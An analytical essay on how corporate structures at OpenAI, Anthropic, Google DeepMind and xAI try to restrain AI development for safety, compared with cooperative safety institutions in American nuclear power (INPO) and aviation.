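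However, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to building AGI. A rival that thought it met all three conditions could not make OpenAI keep its promise. The promise also becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, because a company on the verge of building it would be giving up nearly everything its investors had paid for. An outside panel that judged when the conditions were met would make the promise more believable, though its members would face extraordinary pressure.

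OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Its directors came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023, when they asked Amodei about merging the two companies and replacing Altman as chief executive. He declined both, according to a Reuters report that month. The directors made the offer during a crisis, and it is not clear that the charter influenced them much.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

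The crisis began on November 17, 2023, when four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the operating company, learned of the decision only moments before the announcement.

Fried and Reiter find that OpenAI's directors appear to have had no legal obligation except to the mission. When the company's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. But about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. He returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

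Altman's dismissal tested the board's power over a chief executive more than its power over a dangerous product. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety and the pace of new products played some part. In 2026, former directors testified in court that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

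On any of these accounts, the directors had complete legal control but could not enforce a decision that both the staff and the main supplier of computing power opposed. A narrower decision might have survived. If the board had delayed one model by two months and published its reasons, employees would have had less fear of losing their jobs and the value of their shares, and Microsoft would have had less reason to offer to hire them.

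### What OpenAI's nonprofit can still stop

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

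This is the strongest example at these companies of a safeguard changing something investors wanted. The attorneys general supervise charities, and they could use that authority without owning shares in OpenAI or working there. They would not have lost money by winning a dispute with the company, though losing one might have embarrassed them. The same method would not work at Anthropic or Google, because neither began as a charity.

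OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares. The final terms leave the foundation with several powers:

- It can appoint and remove every director of the business, although holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months.
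- It can veto changes to the company's stated mission and certain major transactions, such as a merger.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

The business's directors must also consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide questions of safety and security. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic's directors have no such instruction. They have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests on every question, however great the danger.

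At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee has to step in to stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings without a vote. But many of their colleagues sit on both boards, and Aprill doubts that people in that position can easily ignore the potential profits.

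The foundation also has money at stake. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's shares would lose $2.6 billion, which it could have spent on charity. Fried and Reiter point out that directors who sit on both boards help choose how to spend that money, so a loss of profit reduces their own influence. Engineers could also take a halted project to another company. For these reasons, Fried and Reiter doubt that the foundation will seriously hurt investors in the near future, though they expect the risk to grow as directors and circumstances change.

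The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. That could mean it is weak, or that managers fix problems early because they expect it to object. Outsiders can't tell which. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose so little that it is hard to judge how well they are governed.

The courts have not added much protection. Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed the purpose he had funded it for, and in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him. Delaware law gives members of the public no right to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. That leaves the attorneys general, who Fried and Reiter worry may lack the staff or political strength to take on OpenAI again.

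### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different structure for their own company. They set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special class of stock lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.

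The trust gained this power in stages. It could first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The second and third stages were due by May 2026 and May 2027, but they came sooner because Anthropic raised enough money. The company later enlarged the board to seven.

In its prospectus, Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees authority over products or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The company must warn the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the trustees objected to one, they would probably have to work through the directors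 they had chosen and replace any who refused to help.

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, left Anthropic's board in May 2026. The trust could have replaced him but still had not by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust then had three of the six directors, and if the board had split evenly over a release, Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie.

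Published accounts disagreed even about which directors the trust had appointed. Fried and Reiter counted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among its appointees in April 2026, while loops counted Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and listed Amodei among the directors elected by shareholders. This disagreement would have made it harder for a rival to judge how much the trust could restrain Anthropic.

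The trustees' expertise has changed too. The first five included Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. As of late October 2026, the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Kingston, a business ethics professor, worries that nobody now on the trust specialises in the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. These trustees might still recognise a reckless decision, but they would depend on others to explain the technical evidence.

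#### Who can overrule the trust

While Anthropic was private, it also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic never published the required majority, although its legal advisers said it would rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

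Fried and Reiter defend this arrangement as a protection against trustees who go too far. They expect investors to use it only when the trustees are plainly unreasonable, since removing them during a real emergency would bring public anger and perhaps government intervention. But investors who doubted that there was an emergency might consider the trustees unreasonable for acting on one, and people are likely to disagree about the danger in the cases where the trust matters most.

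### What Anthropic's share offering changed

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

Anthropic explains in its prospectus that it divided its stock so that outside investors got very little say, less than an ordinary public offering would have given them.

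| Class of stock | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
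| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's founders had never held extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They own only about a tenth of the company, but they and the trust now choose every director between them. So hostile bidders of the kind Hart and Zingales describe cannot win control by buying shares from the public, which removes one possible cause of what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

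The founders have also gained power over the trust. Investors could once disable this safeguard, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That is better for the mission if the founders care more about it than investors do, but worse if the founders themselves need restraining, for instance because they have convinced themselves that only Anthropic can be trusted to build powerful AI.

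*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Anthropic founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. At the offering price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. If a safety decision cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose $400 million from the part they plan to keep and $1.6 billion from the part they plan to give away. The pledge weakens the personal motive for profit, but founders who care deeply about the causes they plan to fund could still feel most of the loss.

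Founder control won't last forever. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. With staggered terms, new shareholders take longer to gain control of a board.

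The prospectus does not clearly give the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that helps choose directors.

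#### Small shareholders and large bills

Going public may have made it easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting its mission. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and mission. At a private company, they need at least 2 percent of the shares, which for Anthropic would be worth $35 billion at its value on the first day of trading. At a listed company, they need only $2 million worth, which a charity or a group of worried employees could put together. Their lawsuit would probably fail, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made that decision. But it could force the company to defend its reasoning in court. Shareholders who wanted more profit could sue in the same way.

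The offering did not remove the pressure to grow. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, so the company is counting on much higher sales. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. He also reports that the company had $131 billion in hand before the offering and was generating cash, so it could afford a short delay, though a long one would be much harder.

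Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit status. If they did, the offering still set a record. Investors may have accepted the mission because they expected it to cost them little. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus encouraged that expectation by playing down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

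Anthropic has twice given up some commercial advantage for safety, by holding back Claude in 2022 and by delaying pretraining in 2026. The first decision came before the trust existed, and Amodei announced the second as chief executive. Both decisions are good reasons to think the current leaders are sincere about the mission, but they are not evidence that the trust could stop different leaders, or the same ones if they changed their minds.

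### Google DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission by bargaining with a buyer. When Google bought the company in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would never use their technology, as Perrigo (2024) recounted in *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. Three years later it had still not said who was on it, according to Hern (2017), in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

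The founders then spent years asking for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 (Olson, 2021, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*). Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the laboratory's ethics.

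By 2021 DeepMind had little leverage because it depended on Google for money and computing power, and Google already owned its work. The founders' best chance to secure independence was before the sale, when they could still have refused it. But Google's wealth meant that DeepMind didn't have to find its own investors, which may have given its researchers more time for work that earned no money.

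The promise about military use did not last either. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that it followed its AI principles and that the contract in question did not cover sensitive military work. In February 2025 Google revised those principles and dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis, who had helped negotiate the 2014 sale, and a Google colleague defended the new principles in *Responsible AI* (2025), arguing that democracies should lead AI development. He may sincerely have changed his mind as the world changed, but a safeguard adds nothing to its author's judgement if it lasts only while the author agrees with it.

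xAI dropped its safeguard altogether. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and by May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it, as Kolodny (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI dropped public benefit corp status while fighting OpenAI*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. A company's owners can vote to end its public benefit status, and Musk was by far the most powerful of xAI's owners. Anthropic would find this harder, because changing its charter takes a decision by the board as well as a shareholder vote, and the trust elects most of the board.

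The law could stop companies from opting out of safeguards in this way. Fan and Nguyen, who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. If every competitor had to have one, a company would not lose investors to less careful rivals by setting one up. The committee would still need real powers and enough information to use them, and the owners would probably still choose its members.

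### When employees object

Employees brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, but some employees at AI companies have since pushed for more caution. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded with a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether working at Anthropic helps reduce it.

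David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson was well placed to compare what the company knew with what it published, so his criticism deserves some weight. But people who resign are not a fair sample of staff, and readers can't check OpenAI's reply without knowing which releases it slowed.

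In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on others to follow the employees who had already left. His advice contradicts the "race to the top" strategy, which depends on careful people joining the most careful company. If many careful employees left, the companies would find it harder to recruit, and there would be more independent experts outside them. But the companies would also lose the employees most likely to notice a problem and object to it.

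On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, critics signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By November 24 the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

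Anthropic's prospectus supports part of the accusation. Mowshowitz finds that using AI to improve AI is central to the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic generally answers such criticism by saying that its rivals would build the technology anyway, and that a careful company can do more good if it is among the leaders. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay, though he said no incident had prompted it.

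The signatures suggest that many well-informed people no longer treat Anthropic's mission as a guarantee. That loss of trust is a practical problem for a company that hopes its rivals will slow down when it does. The signatures do not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

None of these protests has had nearly as much effect as the 2023 letter at OpenAI. A resignation removes one employee, but nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff threatened in that letter to leave at once. The signers also took little risk, because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs doing the same work. Employees who want the work itself to slow down have no such offer.

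## How did nuclear power and aviation get companies to cooperate on safety?

American nuclear utilities and airlines built safety systems that work between companies, whereas a trust or a foundation can restrain only the company it belongs to. Companies in both industries tell each other about their mistakes, and the utilities also inspect and grade each other's plants. Both industries became much safer afterwards, though regulators, insurers and better equipment helped. Neither was racing to be first with a new technology the way AI developers are.

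### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

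A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards, on top of stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their own chief executives. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant has belonged to it since.

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities had no tradition of working together. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees found that officials remembered each utility from that time as an "independent barony". The utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and Rees argues that the industry then became a community whose members held each other to a shared standard.

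### How INPO puts pressure on its members

*Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), gives one of the most detailed public accounts of INPO's methods. The commission wanted the oil industry to set up something similar. About every two years, a team of around 20 people inspects each nuclear site. A third of them are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at how managers respond to problems. The borrowed inspectors take what they learn back to their own plants.

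INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then running. It pays industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot afford, so its inspectors can know as much as the people they inspect.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. In 2010 about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

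Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities have a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of lost power, and it charges less for plants with better INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its insurance. INPO can also suspend a member, but according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had never needed to.

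The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows a plant's results only to its owner, the chief executives of other utilities, the insurer and, on certain terms, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. It removes the plant's name before sharing a lesson with the whole industry. INPO told Congress's audit office that publishing its reports would make staff less candid and push utilities to defend themselves instead of improving.

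This secrecy can keep people who live near a plant from learning about safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit office GAO, found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public warning because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own warnings regardless.

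The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or shut down its reactors. NRC inspectors read INPO's reports at each plant, but under agency policy in 1991 they were not to take copies or base regulatory action on the reports. If INPO finds a serious violation and the utility does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out, so a utility that ignores its peers knows the government may hear about it.

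### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this pressure was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a long letter to the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors found declining standards at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They came back a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Managers reacted defensively, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again and went to see him. By late 1986 the grade had improved slightly, to 4.

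The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They saw operators sleeping on duty, complained to managers without result, and then went to the government. The NRC received the information on March 24, 1987, and a week later ordered the plant to shut down.

*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown order, but Pate attributed it in his own letter to the reports of sleeping. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, and Peach Bottom had kept operating for over a year after getting the lowest possible grade. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management in 1986, but did not order it to close until whistleblowers came forward.

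INPO had more success in changing Philadelphia Electric's leadership. The company's recovery plan focused on the operators, and its executives resisted showing INPO the results of their internal investigation. When they relented, INPO's reviewer read accounts of video games, paper-ball fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate wrote to the board that headquarters was at fault, that nobody there had been held responsible, and that moving the same managers into new positions would not fix the problem. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC.

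Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reports that one reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December. Other utilities concluded that INPO could end careers, but it had done so only after the government had closed the plant and the executives needed others' approval to reopen it.

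### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have at full power all year, and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median reactor was above 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, but plants also have to report most such events to the government.

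It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners replaced unreliable equipment. INPO itself partly credits new steam generators. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased output. Such a model depends on its builders' assumptions about how plants would have run without INPO.

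Some economists credit the profit motive for improvements in nuclear safety. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that market reforms coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but small gains or none elsewhere.

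The effect on safety may be small. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it identified as problems in this research's data and methods, and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. Markets can also explain at most part of the rise in American reactors' average output, which had already reached about 77 percent of the maximum by 1995, before any of the sales. INPO probably contributed to that earlier rise, along with the NRC and 15 years of practice.

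### Davis-Besse, again

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor. Boric acid, which plants add to cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin lining held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

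The industry had plenty of warning. French engineers had found similar cracks in 1991, and American plants had reported damage from boric acid for decades. But in 1993 groups of plant owners concluded that inspectors would notice a leak long before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. Both expected the leaking water to leave dry crystals, which hardly corrode steel. Tests had shown that wet acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew about those tests. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the plant, the industry and the agency had all failed to follow up on what they knew.

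Cooperation had helped a mistake spread. When companies pool their expertise and the regulator relies on it, they can all come to share a wrong assumption, leaving nobody to challenge it. Sam Collins, an NRC official, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that "you can't ever assume that you know it all."

The regulator was also too trusting. It considered Davis-Besse's owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. In late 2001 it drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that senior officials had delayed the shutdown partly to limit the financial harm to the owner, according to an article summarised in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

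INPO's teams visit every plant about every two years, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse probably took several years, so at least one team probably visited while it was spreading. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it missed the danger or warned the owner, who didn't act. INPO later called the case a defining moment. It had managers at every plant discuss what went wrong, and in 2003 it started special inspections for leaks.

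### Why the utilities cooperated

Nuclear companies cooperated partly because they shared liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and amended in 1975, makes the owners of large reactors pay for each other's accidents. Each owner buys a fixed amount of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner contributes up to a limit, now about $166 million, for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

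When the utilities founded INPO, however, the limit was only $5 million per reactor. Even in 1987, the insurance and contributions together came to only about $660 million (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). A severe accident could cost far more, and the Act caps what the companies owe. The Act therefore gave each owner a reason to watch the others but spared them all most of the cost of a disaster. Liability alone can hardly explain why chief executives agreed to such intrusive inspections in 1979.

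Fear for the whole industry was probably the stronger motive. A second accident might have led politicians to close every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. This is what Rees's title means by "hostages." Such a reaction can also spread to other countries. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany went on to close all its nuclear plants.

The utilities also had little to lose by cooperating. Each sold electricity in its own area, at prices that state regulators usually set high enough to cover reasonable expenses. A utility could therefore spend more on safety or help a neighbouring utility without losing customers. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a company had almost nothing to gain by racing while the others cooperated.

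INPO survived after many plants began to compete, which suggests that monopolies were helpful but not essential. But competition in electricity is unusual, because every plant sells the same product and a reactor in Texas gains almost nothing if one in Ohio closes. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman 2014) attributes the safety record under competition to plant managers having their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, whereas an AI company can often go on selling a model whose safety is in doubt.

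#### Start-ups that have not joined

It is not yet clear whether new reactor companies will cooperate on safety as older ones have. In April 2026, Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors to have joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the new companies come from Silicon Valley, and most have never built a reactor. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies question anything that does not directly add to their profits.

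Some of the nine may join later. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join in 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for very small reactors. The supplier programme is different from full membership, which is for companies that run plants. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies outside the programme.

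The newcomers have weaker reasons to join INPO than the utilities had. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay into the shared liability fund for them, and many of the new designs are smaller than that. A start-up with no operating plant has no income to lose from a shutdown, and every month it spends on INPO's standards could put it behind its competitors. Yet an accident at a newcomer's plant could still hurt the older companies. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections of existing plants, and its chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason. That argument will be weaker for newcomers that stay outside INPO.

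### Airlines and the reports nobody punishes

Aviation had a case similar to the Davis-Besse valve. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a landing clearance and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks after the near miss, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood the same procedure and flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

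The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a scheme for reporting mistakes confidentially. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days usually escapes a penalty, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent in well over a million reports.

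The scheme gives people a selfish reason to be honest. The number of reports is an imperfect measure of danger, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, and a rise may just mean that more people trust the system. But even one report can reveal a confusing procedure before it causes a fatal accident.

In 1996 two crashes killed 340 people in the United States. The government and the industry then set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brought together airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA. It aimed to cut the fatality rate in American commercial aviation by 80 percent within ten years. The members studied past accidents by type and estimated how many each possible remedy would have prevented and what it would cost. They then agreed to adopt the best remedies, mostly without waiting for new rules. One of these was equipment that warns pilots when they are about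 to fly into the ground.

By 2008 the team reported that the fatality rate had fallen 83 percent. Some of this may have been luck, since the rate depends heavily on a few large crashes and the target was set after an especially bad year. Newer aircraft also helped, and the FAA required some of the equipment. But the improvement lasted. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another crash that killed more than a few people.

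That period ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners at that airport in just over three years. Sharing information prevents accidents only if someone is responsible for using it, and nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route had acted on these records.

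### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines compete over fares but share safety information because passengers frightened by one airline's crash may stop flying altogether. Aircraft makers are in a different position because Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners, and an airline that loses confidence in one can order from the other.

In 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, many of them a new model that used less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but instead it quickly offered the 737 MAX, a decades-old design with larger engines. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing left this software, which relied on a single sensor, out of the pilots' manual. Extra training would have made the plane more expensive for airlines, and Boeing had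 promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator time.

In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX failed, flight-control software repeatedly forced the nose down, and 189 people died. Another crew had regained control of the same aircraft after the same fault the day before, but their report left out important details. After the crash, the FAA estimated that, without a remedy, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet worldwide.

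Boeing belonged to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team while it developed the 737 MAX and when two of the planes crashed. The team was good at finding dangers that no member had a reason to hide, but Boeing was in close competition and had a strong reason to hide problems with the plane. The FAA had also handed much of the work of approving the design to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the plane's flight-control software. Neither crash affected the team's main measure of success, because both airlines were foreign.

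Boeing's direct costs eventually exceeded $20 billion, but these losses came too late to change the design, and its only major rival gained from them. Companies cooperated least where one could benefit from another's accident.

### Which of these conditions do AI companies share?

Frontier AI developers resemble the utilities in some ways and Boeing in others.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Airlines | Frontier AI developers |
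|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes | Yes, to a lesser degree | Yes for a catastrophe, uncertain for smaller accidents |
| Companies share the cost of an accident | Yes, up to a cap | No | No |
| A regulator can stop operations | Yes | Yes | No comparable American licensing agency |
| Companies can let rivals see how they work | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| Being first is worth little | Yes | Yes | No |

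AI developers are partly hostage to each other's safety, since a catastrophe would ruin them all. Amodei has urged every developer to treat OpenAI's agent incident as its own, much as INPO wants utilities to treat each other's failures. But the effect of a smaller AI accident would depend on whom the public blamed. If people blamed AI in general, every developer would suffer and would have reason to watch the others. If they blamed one company, its customers could switch to a competitor within days, much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft.

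AI companies could copy confidential incident reporting more easily than the other safety practices used in nuclear power and aviation. It does not require them to slow down, and a neutral organisation could remove details that would embarrass a company or help its rivals, as NASA does for pilots. Incident reporting would reveal mistakes more reliably than deliberate shortcuts, because the people responsible have more reason to hide shortcuts.

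INPO's inspections would be harder for AI companies to copy. An engineer who inspects another utility's plant learns little that would help win its customers, but a Google researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn a better training method. Independent inspectors would reduce that risk, but chief executives might take their criticism less seriously than criticism from peers. INPO's two-year cycle would also be far too slow for companies that release several models a year.

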